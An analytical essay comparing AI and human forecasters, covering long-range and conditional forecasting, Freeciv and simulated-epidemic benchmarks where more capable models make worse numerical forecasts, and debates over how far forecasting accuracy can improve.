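Scores improved with distance, probably because the more distant questions were easier. Forecasters gave those questions more extreme probabilities. The difference between the last two columns is between 0.022 and 0.024 in every row, so the forecasters' own probabilities account for nearly all the improvement. Accuracy on any single question can still fall with distance while the average across different questions rises, so the scores probably don't mean that people forecast better five years ahead than one year ahead. Comparing AI forecasts at five years and one year would have the same problem unless the comparison used the same events.

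The hobbyists also expected too many events to happen, especially at long range. An AI system could beat them just by learning that most proposed events don't happen, even if it had no more information about any particular event. A convincing long-range test would therefore need to compare the system with forecasters who already know this.

Even superforecasters may lack the right habits for distant questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" works well over weeks but may be wrong over decades. Someone making ten-year forecasts also gets very little feedback in a lifetime. AI developers lack this feedback too, because they can't train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet, and older outcomes risk contamination because the model may already have seen them.

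Yann Riviere, the forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead. Mantic builds AI forecasters, so this claim goes against its commercial interest. But it is an opinion, and the newspaper noted that competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test it rigorously.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI's progress every year. That summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it then solved one.

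Some experts don't think there is anything wrong with the forecasters' methods. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI milestones tend to arrive together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance. If the milestones are independent, the chance that five or more happen is about 0.2%. But if a single breakthrough would bring all ten, there is a 10% chance that they all happen, and the ten apparent mistakes would come from one unlikely event.

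This explanation works better for one bad year than for several. Forecasters saw each year's results before making their next forecasts, so they could have corrected a tendency to aim too low. Good forecasters shouldn't keep missing in the same direction. Still, lists of famous misses are a biased sample, because people rarely collect correct forecasts of AI progress.

Another explanation is that the usual method, which starts with a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly, works badly for forecasting AI progress. People who reasoned from broad ideas such as scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more compute, may have done better. If so, AI systems that forecast in the usual way could make the same errors as superforecasters, and a comparison would show the two as equally accurate even though both were wrong.

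Prompting doesn't easily solve this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when someone asks an AI to assume progress will be fast, it raises its probabilities on all AI-related questions without really working out the implications.

### Conditional forecasts and the effects of an action

A conditional question asks how likely an event is if something else happens. The models that did worse on these questions in the institute's test apparently didn't entirely understand the concept. The experts expect this ability to improve gradually and think AI is still worse at it than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The test is good reason to doubt this ability, but Astral Codex Ten reports no scores from it, so its account doesn't show how large the gap was or how much of it remains.

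Forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its system forecasts both branches together so that they remain coherent. Coherence means that the probabilities fit the equation

P(event) = P(condition) × P(event if condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(event if it doesn't).

If the condition has a 50% chance of holding, forecasts of 40% if it holds and 20% if it doesn't imply an overall probability of 30%. Forecasts of 60% and 0% also imply 30%, but the difference between them is three times as large. A system can therefore be coherent, and accurate on the ordinary question, while being badly wrong about how much the condition matters. In each case the condition either holds or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes and check the difference directly.

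Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show what an action causes. Suppose a hospital's computers are unstable in one week out of five. In those weeks, the chance of an outage is 30% without a repair and 20% with one. In stable weeks, it is 2% without a repair and 1% with one. Staff make repairs in 80% of the unstable weeks and 10% of the stable ones. Outages then occur in about 14% of the weeks with a repair but only 3.5% of the weeks without one, although repairs reduce the risk in both kinds of week. A forecaster who learned from these records could correctly predict more outages after repairs, but a manager who stopped repairs because of that forecast would cause more outages.

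The forecaster can avoid the mistake by making separate forecasts for stable and unstable weeks. Astral Codex Ten describes extending this idea to many variables. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables would be very laborious for people but easy for an AI. The method works only if the variables include everything important that affects both the decision and the outcome. At least one company is already trying something like it, but there are no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test causal forecasts, because researchers can replay a game with only one decision changed.

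Someone deciding whether to approve an action needs to forecast how much it would change the chance of harm. This is especially hard if the action is new and has no obvious base rate.

A track record of past approvals would help, but it would take many actions to become informative. Suppose actions of a certain type raise the chance of a serious fault from 2% to 5%. One forecaster accounts for this and predicts 5%, while another ignores it and predicts 2%. The better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009, and detecting that lead with 80% probability would take about 1,650 independent actions. The record would also omit actions that the approver rejected, so if the AI exaggerates the danger of a good proposal, the error may never be discovered.

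The approver also has to know which consequences to ask about, whereas existing tests supply the questions. Good Judgment reports that leading models still struggle to write clear questions on complex topics. In its trial runs, the models' questions relied on data that didn't exist and missed important political context. If the approver of a hospital's software change asks only about outages, an accurate answer won't reveal that the change could expose patients' records.

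## Experiments on simulated worlds and historical series

A computer game can resolve a long-range forecasting question within minutes. Researchers pause the game partway through, ask a model to forecast how the game will continue, then resume it and score the forecast. The outcome can't be in the model's training data or in search results, because the researchers have only just generated the game. They can also replay the game from the same point with one thing changed.

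*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, collect money, discover technologies and fight each other. The computer plays every side. At turn 60 of each of 11 games, the model gets a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's history so far. It then forecasts outcomes at seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. Some questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For others, the model forecasts the number of cities by giving five figures, which it thinks the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

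The models had little trouble reading the reports. All nine that Lee and colleagues examined closely had Brier scores below 0.032 (lower is better) on yes-or-no questions about turn 60 itself. Forecasting was much harder, and their average score rose to 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.264 at turn 270. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so at long range a model could beat most of the others just by being less overconfident.

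### Opposite trends in the same games

The same three researchers used these games in a companion study to test whether more capable models forecast better. They tested 29 models from seven developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and used up to 28 of them in the main comparisons. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index. A correlation of +1 between capability and accuracy would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

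| Questions | Correlation at turn 90 | Correlation at turn 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no (Brier score) | +0.63 | +0.56 |
| Numerical (CRPS) | +0.67 | −0.42 |

The yes-or-no figures in the table come from Lee and colleagues, who tested 31 models. The companion study found a correlation of +0.45 on these questions with all seven dates combined. So more capable models did better on both kinds of question at short range, but at long range they did better on one kind and worse on the other.

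The wording of the questions doesn't explain this. The researchers also used the five figures each model gave for a numerical question to calculate the implied probability that the outcome would exceed a threshold, set at the median outcome. For the quantities most likely to decline, the correlation was +0.50 when they scored this probability and −0.51 when they scored the five figures themselves with CRPS.

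The reversal was strongest for a civilisation's treasury, with a correlation of −0.46 at turn 270. The correlation was −0.36 for territory, but only about −0.1 for population and number of cities. It was slightly positive for the overall score and for the number of technologies, which can't fall. Treasuries are very unstable in these games, and 91% ended more than 40% below their peak. Without the treasury questions, the correlation for the other declining quantities weakened to −0.26 at turn 270, which could be chance (p = 0.18), but it was still −0.42 at turn 240.

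The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the negative correlation either. Several of the 28 models are near-duplicates, but keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened the correlation at turn 270 to −0.68. It stayed negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per family.

The small number of games is a bigger weakness. The 330 numerical questions for each date come from only 11 games, and a single war can ruin several civilisations at once. The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of models but not the choice of games. Running a hundred new games would therefore test the result better than adding more models.

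### How a better model can make a larger error

The mechanism starts with capable models' ability to detect accelerating growth. In the three five-turn periods before turn 60, Komi's treasury grew by 24, 30 and 41 gold, reaching 261. If it keeps adding 41 gold every five turns, it will hold about 2,000 by turn 270. If it keeps growing by the latest percentage, about 19% every five turns, it will hold about 340,000. A stronger model detects the acceleration and gives more weight to the higher projection, while a weak model may detect only that the treasury is rising.

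At turn 270, more capable models gave wider ranges, almost entirely by raising their upper estimates relative to outcomes. The share of outcomes below a model's 90% figure rose with capability (+0.53), while the share below its 10% figure barely changed (+0.01). This was partly an improvement, because most models' upper estimates were too low. On average, only 61% of outcomes were below the 90% figure.

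But growth often stops, because a civilisation spends its gold or loses a war. A very high upper estimate is then far from the outcome, and CRPS penalises that distance. Lee and colleagues report that by the last two dates, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the 10th-percentile forecast of the model in their example.

A yes-or-no question can fail to reveal the error. Suppose six out of ten treasuries end at 1,000 gold and the other four fall to 200. A weak forecaster gives each treasury a 50% chance of ending at 200 and a 50% chance of ending at 1,000. A strong forecaster correctly gives a 40% chance of a fall to 200, but expects 3,000 gold otherwise.

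| Forecaster | Brier score for "more than 500 gold?" | CRPS, in gold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 200 |
| Strong | 0.24 | 912 |

Lower is better in both columns. The strong forecaster wins on the yes-or-no question because 60% is the right probability, and the score on that question doesn't depend on whether the treasury ends at 1,000 or 3,000. CRPS adds up the squared error at every threshold. When a treasury falls to 200, the strong forecaster has given only a 40% chance of staying below each threshold between 200 and 3,000, so the squared error at each is 0.36 and the total is 0.36 × 2,800 = 1,008. The weak forecaster's squared error is 0.25 at each threshold between 200 and 1,000, for a total of 200. When a treasury reaches 1,000, the strong forecaster scores 848 and the weak forecaster scores 200.

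The researchers recommend that forecasting benchmarks use CRPS or a similar score, or include yes-or-no questions with high thresholds. The thresholds would have to be very high. On historical measles data, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and capable models had better Brier scores at every one, but the weaker models still had better CRPS scores. The capable models' extra error must come mostly from thresholds that very few outcomes reach, like 2,000 gold in the example.

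The result also depends on the units, and a trend that holds in one unit may be weaker or disappear in the other. The strong forecaster's CRPS is 4.6 times the weak one's when measured in gold, but only 1.9 times when measured in logarithms, where going from 100 to 1,000 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers argue that a forecasting score should capture the penalty for large overshoots. That seems right for a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, since each unnecessary bed costs money, but less clearly right for someone who only needs to know whether an outbreak will involve hundreds of people or thousands.

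### Simulated epidemics

To find out what kind of growth causes the problem, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each day,

new infections = β × susceptible people × infected people ÷ population,

where β is the transmission rate, and a fixed share of the infected recover. Cases accelerate at first, then slow down as fewer susceptible people remain. An intervention between day 70 and day 149 also cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw the first 60 days of case numbers and forecast the numbers 30 to 210 days later. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.57.

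As a control, the researchers used series that grew linearly and then suddenly dropped. More capable models did not do worse on these. The study reports the result inconsistently, with no correlation in one place and +0.52 and +0.59 in others, but none of these figures shows a reversal. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was +0.70. A sudden drop is therefore not enough to cause the reversal, and accelerating growth seems to be necessary. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth without a break, so the experiment can't separate the effect of acceleration alone from that of acceleration followed by a break.

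The errors can become enormous because growth compounds. If 15% of infected people recover each day and each infects 2.5 others, cases initially rise by 22.5% a day. After 210 days at that rate, they would have multiplied by about 3 × 10¹⁸. None of the simulated populations had more than a million people, but the models received only a list of numbers, with no indication of the population size or that the numbers were infections. With so little information, giving some probability to very high values isn't unreasonable, and an epidemiologist given the same unlabeled list might do it too.

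### Size and post-training in Llama-3.1

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides capability, so a more controlled experiment compared versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Post-training is the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Each version received the numbers from 100 simulated epidemics and continued each series ten times. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead, where lower is better. The trimmed mean excludes the highest and lowest results.

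| Version of Llama-3.1 | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight-line growth, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Both size and post-training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they worsened them far more than either did alone. They had little effect on forecasts of straight-line growth or on epidemic forecasts 16 days ahead. For the latter, the four median scores were between 1,000 and 1,500.

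The medians are more informative than the trimmed means. An error of 10¹⁶ cases in a population of at most a million shows that some forecasts were absurd, and any user would discard those. But the larger model's typical forecast was also worse, with a median error 3.6 times the smaller model's before post-training and 100 times the smaller model's after it.

The effect of size before post-training is the easiest result to interpret, because these versions are trained to continue text. The post-trained versions are meant to answer questions, so their poor scores may partly reflect the unusual task of continuing a bare list of numbers without instructions. Post-training also combines several steps that Meta doesn't release separately, so the experiment can't show which of them is responsible. Llama-3.1 dates from July 2024 and doesn't reason at length before answering, so today's models may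 handle the same series differently.

### Epidemics, house prices and inflation from the past

The researchers then found the same reversal in real data on COVID-19 cases, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not in data on influenza. Accelerating growth in an infectious disease therefore does not always produce the reversal.

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because the growth trend had already ended in them, which makes the test unfair to forecasters who expected growth to continue. A forecaster who gives continued growth a 30% chance is well calibrated if growth continues in 30% of all cases. On a set that contains only the other 70%, this forecaster seems to expect too much growth, and one who never considers continued growth looks better. The housing and hyperinflation samples are also small, with 19 metropolitan areas and 12 episodes.

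The measles data avoid this problem. They consist of 1,339 series of weekly cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The researchers included every season with enough data and a peak above 50 cases, however severe it became. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead (p = 0.036). This result is less robust than the Freeciv one, because leaving out three Mistral models weakens the correlation to −0.20 (p = 0.34).

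Sixteen weeks ahead, the models' measles forecasts were usually much too low, and only 21% of outcomes fell below their 90th-percentile forecasts. This also doesn't fit the explanation that models expect too much growth. More capable models underestimated less, but their average error was probably larger because a minority of their forecasts were far too high. At 20 weeks, five models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while some of the best models at 16 weeks had averages around 400. A correlation based on average errors therefore depends heavily on how far off each model's worst forecasts are, and much less on how good its typical forecast is.

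Most of these runs gave the models unlabelled numbers, which prevented them from using memorized outcomes but also from using background knowledge about epidemics or inflation. Labelling the numbers reversed the trend for COVID-19, so that capable models did better, and weakened it for measles and house prices. However, the COVID-19 label may also have let models use memorized information about the course of the pandemic, so some of the improvement could be contamination instead of better forecasting.

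Naming the subject did not improve forecasts of hyperinflation, even though the models knew about the crises. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. Knowing that a country's prices had been rising uncontrollably apparently didn't help the models judge how far the rise would go or when it would end.

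In the runs on historical and simulated series, the researchers also set the models' reasoning to the lowest available level, which could matter because more reasoning usually improved accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions. But when they allowed three of the most capable models to reason much more about measles, the models' long-range scores barely changed. The Freeciv runs used labelled reports and each model's default reasoning setting, and the reversal was, if anything, stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default (−0.56, p = 0.07). Too little reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. A system that looked up how similar outbreaks had ended might still avoid the error, but none of these tests included such a system.

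### People and numerical forecasts

The companion study didn't compare the models with human forecasters, so it can't show whether people do better on these questions. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot in which ten people answered 24 numerical questions about two Freeciv games. The participants' combined forecast scored 0.154 on a rescaled CRPS, where lower is better, which was no better than the 0.152 obtained by spreading the probability evenly over the five available ranges.

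The models scored worse on the same scale, but they answered different questions. The five ranges also kept the people from making the models' worst mistake by limiting how high their answers could go, whereas a model could name any figure. A fair comparison would give both sides the same questions and ranges, and would use better forecasters than ten members of the general public.

Progress looks better on real numerical questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time. The 1,000 questions came from news articles, and the models could search an archive of older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of answers inside its ranges, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same developer. All the models were overconfident, especially about large numbers. Most models' ranges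 contained the answer over 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

This is consistent with the Freeciv result, where capable models also had more outcomes below their upper estimates but their CRPS got worse. A model can always include more answers by giving wider ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalises width, and GPT-5.1 did better on it than the newer GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's ranges contained slightly more answers (75.3% against 74.6%). The score uses logarithms, so it would penalise a huge overshoot much less than CRPS does.

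Many of the questions probably don't involve the kind of growth that caused trouble in Freeciv, and some barely require forecasting. The answers to two of the paper's three sample questions were public before the archive ended in August 2025. One question was about the death toll of the Air India crash that June, and the other was about a climate finance target that governments had agreed on in November 2024.

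The Metaculus tournaments also score whole distributions, and the bot team was slightly ahead of the Pros on numerical questions in spring 2026. Those questions resolved within months, so they are closer to turn 90 than to turn 270. At turn 90, capable models were better on both kinds of question.

### A larger set of games

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to an independent follow-up. It also uses Freeciv, but with 475 games instead of 11. Models forecast the same five figures, and each model's forecast is compared with one that extends the existing trend. Models must also infer hidden facts about the game, such as how aggressive each civilisation is, and predict what would happen after a change.

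The overall score runs from 0% for a baseline to 100% for a forecaster who knows everything about the game except future random events. The best of the 11 models reached 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51% when the researchers gave it tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other games. Much of the models' error therefore comes from not knowing how these games usually develop. The same lack of knowledge may help explain the inverse trend, since a forecaster who knew that nine out of ten treasuries end far below their peak would be slower to predict runaway growth.

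However, the benchmark isn't a good test of whether the inverse trend is real. Li and colleagues score treasury and population on a logarithmic scale and limit how much a model can lose on any group of quantities in one game. Both choices are sensible for ranking models, but they remove most of the penalty for extreme overshoots, which had made capable models look worse. Rescoring the same forecasts in ordinary units, without the limit, would show whether the trend appears in a much larger set of games.

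Overall scores on CivWorldBench matched the models' rankings on real-world forecasting leaderboards more closely than they matched a general capability index. This suggests that forecasting is a partly separate skill, though the comparison is rough because it covers at most 11 models. Across 30 models, scores on ForecastBench-Sim's yes-or-no questions correlated moderately (+0.43) with scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions.

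Both projects also tested forecasts of an action's effects. Lee and colleagues tried two changes at turn 60, giving a civilisation 500 gold and switching its government to a republic. All nine models forecast the changed game better when they knew about the change, but their forecasts could still be very inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the original game but 0.360 on the version with the republic, much worse than answering 50% every time.

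Li and colleagues tested 11 kinds of change and measured the predicted effect directly:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects).

A model that always predicts no effect scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. If a change adds 100 gold and the model predicts 230, the score is −0.3. In the main setting, nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. Chance events limit even an ideal forecaster to 0.39, but they can't make a score negative.

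Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after edits that had almost no effect as after edits that had a real one. When asked whether an action is risky, such a model may therefore estimate a large effect even if there is none. Lee and colleagues present their two changes only as a demonstration, so the larger test is better evidence. With the manual and tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13, a third of the way from the score for predicting no effect to the ceiling.

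## Theoretical limits on how far a forecaster can lead

How far an AI can pull ahead of human forecasters depends on how much of the humans' error is avoidable. If q is an event's true chance given the available information and p is the forecast, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible uncertainty, and (p − q)² is the avoidable error.

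Suppose every event in a set has a q of either 0.1 or 0.9. Then q(1 − q) is always 0.09, so no forecaster can expect to score below 0.09. A human group that scores 0.10 has an avoidable error of 0.01, the same as if its forecasts were always ten percentage points away from q. An AI can expect to beat this group by at most 0.01. If the AI's forecasts were always five points away from q, it would score 0.0925, which would give it three quarters of the possible lead.

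A well-calibrated forecaster can still be far from this floor. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same two probabilities and considers a forecaster who answers 50% every time. If the two kinds of event are equally common, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, of which 0.16 is avoidable. Recalibration can't lower the score, because the forecasts are the same for likely and unlikely events.

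### More information lowers the floor

The value of q for an event depends on what the forecaster can find out. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who flips a fair coin twice and asks for the chance of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, which lowers the expected score to 0.125. Someone who has seen both tosses can score 0.

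Paid data could have the same effect on the events with chances of 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the data reveal that half of the events at 0.9 are certain and the other half have a chance of 0.8, with a matching split among the events at 0.1. The floor falls from 0.09 to 0.08, and the AI's possible lead over people without the data doubles to 0.02. The average irreducible uncertainty falls even though some chances move towards 50%. Faster reading works in the same way if the important facts are public but people can't read all the documents before the deadline. In both cases, the increase in the possible lead lasts only until people get the same information.

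However, more information of one kind doesn't guarantee a better score. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that a better-informed forecaster can always do at least as well as another, but only if the first forecaster's information is enough to reproduce the statistical behaviour of the other's forecasts. An AI that reads every public document may not meet this condition if its rival is an analyst who can call officials. In that case, the theory can't determine which will score better.

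Misused information can also make forecasts worse. In another version of the coin example, the forecaster hears the results of two tosses and doesn't realise that only one of them counts. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, and is wrong a quarter of the time. The resulting score of 0.25 is worse than that of a forecaster who knows nothing. Satopää and colleagues call such variation noise, because it is unrelated to the outcome. In four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they found that training, teamwork and the selection of top performers improved people's forecasts mainly by reducing noise.

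Removing noise brings a forecaster closer to the floor but doesn't lower it. An AI system can easily remove some noise by averaging many runs, but the best human teams have probably removed much of theirs already, so a large lead over them would have to come mostly from finding more information or using it better. Some evidence suggests that training can help with this. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same three-part analysis to language models trained with several different rewards. The model rewarded with the Brier score had the largest estimated gain from information, and noise reduction contributed little to its improvement. "Information" here includes better use of the same sources, so the result doesn't mean that training lowered the floor.

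Nobody can directly measure the lowest possible error in forecasting real events. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers can never know whether they have removed all the avoidable error, because something not yet measured might improve the forecast. A plateau in AI's lead over people therefore couldn't prove that forecasters had reached the limit, though a lead that kept growing could show that people had been well short of it.

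### The case that people are near the limit

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly against teams of humans, and especially against teams using simple automated tools. They think forecasts of these events have a high irreducible error and that human performance is already close to it.

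The prediction is hard to test because they don't define "meaningfully". They also admit it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If a bot won only because it was better calibrated, they could reasonably say they had allowed for that kind of lead.

The most relevant data, on sports and films, come from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For football and baseball, the model used only home advantage and each team's recent win record. For films, it used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the title. The baseline made the same forecast every time, using only home teams' usual chance of winning or the average revenue of recent films. The table gives the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

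| What they forecast | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning margin in American football, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Whether the home team wins at baseball | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Opening-weekend film revenue, natural logarithm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets' advantage over the simple models was 3% in football and 6% for films. These advantages would be about twice as large in squared error, which the Brier score uses, but they are still small for markets that attract so much money or attention. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

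Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied this conclusion to AI in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026). Reeves compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly but not significantly better at forecasting than the best people. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, and doesn't share the view that it is a normal technology. The prediction about forecasting covers only the next couple of years, and Reeves allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

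The limit on forecasting accuracy is also low for social media. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had an exceptional amount of data, including how the same content had performed before, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, much better predictions were possible only with perfect knowledge of the system, and even small errors in estimating a product's quality lowered the limit on accuracy considerably.

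These studies show that extra effort can bring small returns, but they don't show that the remaining error is irreducible. A market and a simple model can have similar scores because both lack the same information. *AIA Forecaster* also provides some direct evidence that market forecasts can be improved. It reported that a blend of its system's forecasts and the market price was more accurate than the price alone, which would be impossible on average if the price were already the best forecast possible from the information behind both.

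### Alexander's case for more room

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Reeves in August 2026 that sports are a poor guide to other events because leagues deliberately make them unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner.

Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the football analysis for games between winning and losing teams. The two markets still had only a small advantage, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points against the simple model's 13.5. Film revenues aren't designed to be unpredictable, and there the simple model removed about 87% of the baseline's squared error, while the market removed about 11% of what was left. Alexander replies that the number of screens already separates an obscure independent film from a Disney blockbuster, so any further gain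 is respectable.

Alexander's other main argument is that skill has already made a much larger difference in geopolitics than in sports. In the sports data, markets had a Brier score 0.04 better than a forecast of 50% on every question. The Metaculus Pros beat that baseline by 0.13. This shows that the limit in sports doesn't apply to geopolitics, but not how much better than the Pros a forecaster could do. Part of their 0.13 comes from questions that are easy for almost everyone, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

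To estimate how much room for improvement remains, Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, the Pros score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best human team, Samotsvety, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander then uses three other cases to estimate how far a forecaster could surpass the best people.

| Source of the assumed gain | AI's maximum score | Average AI forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% | Equivalent Brier lead |
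|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Samotsvety over other professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| Best possible chess over top human play | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

The last column, which isn't Alexander's, assumes that the AI is well calibrated. Such an AI could average 54% on the events that happen by giving half of all the events a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. Its expected Brier score would be 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23, against 0.25 for the market. This lead of 0.02 is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, though it applies only to markets at 50%, where there is most room to improve.

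The results from Goel's study and the Brier scores are measurements, but many of the numbers behind the table are guesses. Alexander says that some positions on the scale came from "napkin math" that relied increasingly on AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from its own track-record page, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested 40 for messier conditions. The ceiling is Samotsvety's score plus its gain over the Pros, so it is 65 if Samotsvety scores 50 (a gain of 15 points) but only 45 if it scores 40 (a gain of 5).

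The chess figure is even more speculative, because there is no particular reason to think people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess. Computers can now beat top players after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds to three for perfect play. The three comparisons make it plausible that a forecaster could do moderately better than the best people, but they can't establish how much better.

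Reeves's comparison with the weather doesn't settle the matter either. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that chaotic systems limit AI and people alike, Alexander agreed that nobody can predict the weather six months from now, but pointed out that six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990. Both could be right, since short-range forecasts can improve even if chaos rules out long-range ones. Yan and Rahal also note that the irreducible part of the error grows the further ahead one forecasts, since a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

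### What the next two years could show

AI is already close to the level of the best human forecasters, and both sides expect it to get there. They disagree about how far ahead it will then go. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the top Pros, and that AI was improving by 0.9 points a month. If that continued and the Pros stayed at 36, AI would lead by about 6 points in July 2027 and 17 points in July 2028. The lead should level off at a few points if Reeves is right, and be too small to matter if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within one year and a decisive answer within two.

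One year may be too short, because a lead of 6 points is only slightly larger than the 5 points usually detectable in a season as precise as spring 2026. Two years should be enough to tell a lead of 17 points from one of 2 or 3. But even if the trend continues, AI wouldn't reach Alexander's lowest ceiling, 56, until late 2028, so two more years of steady progress couldn't show whether the ceiling was 56 or 85.

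A flat result would be harder to interpret than a growing lead, since the Pros use AI too and could be improving at the same rate. People also disagree about which human forecasters are the best. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch stresses that Metaculus Pros are not the superforecasters certified by his company, Good Judgment. Hatch has invited the leading AI developers to a contest in which both sides would answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, but none had accepted when the article was written. Using the same information would make the contest a good test of judgment, but it would also remove any advantage from better data, which could account for most of the possible lead.

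### What a small lead is worth

A small lead can be valuable to somebody who uses it often. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and a forecaster knows that the chance is 52%. The forecaster's expected lead over the market in Brier score is only 0.02² = 0.0004. A single $100 bet either wins or loses $100, with an expected profit of $4 before fees, so the result is mostly luck. Over 10,000 independent bets, the expected profit is $40,000 with a standard deviation of about $10,000, so an overall loss is very unlikely.

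Goel and colleagues accepted that small differences in accuracy matter in betting and high-speed trading. They doubted that a few percentage points would matter much in politics, policy or business, where important decisions are infrequent and a forecast is only one of many sources of error. This argument is weaker now that forecasts are cheap enough for an organisation to use them for hundreds of smaller decisions. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about a project to halve the number of common colds, the answer took five minutes and cost $8. He thought a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

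Rare, costly events can make a tiny lead valuable even in a single year. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, whose chances of a $10 million accident average 1%. Preventing an accident would cost $200,000 per site. A forecaster who gives every site a 1% chance puts the expected loss at $100,000 per site, less than the cost of prevention, so the company takes no precautions and expects to lose $100 million in total.

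A better forecaster identifies 100 sites with a 5.5% chance and 900 with a 0.5% chance. The company now spends $20 million on precautions at the riskier sites and expects to lose $45 million at the others, so its total cost falls by $35 million. Yet the better forecaster's lead in Brier score is only about 0.0002, far too small for ForecastBench or a Metaculus season to detect. If the precautions cost $600,000 per site, they wouldn't be worth buying even at a 5.5% risk, and the better forecasts would save the company nothing.
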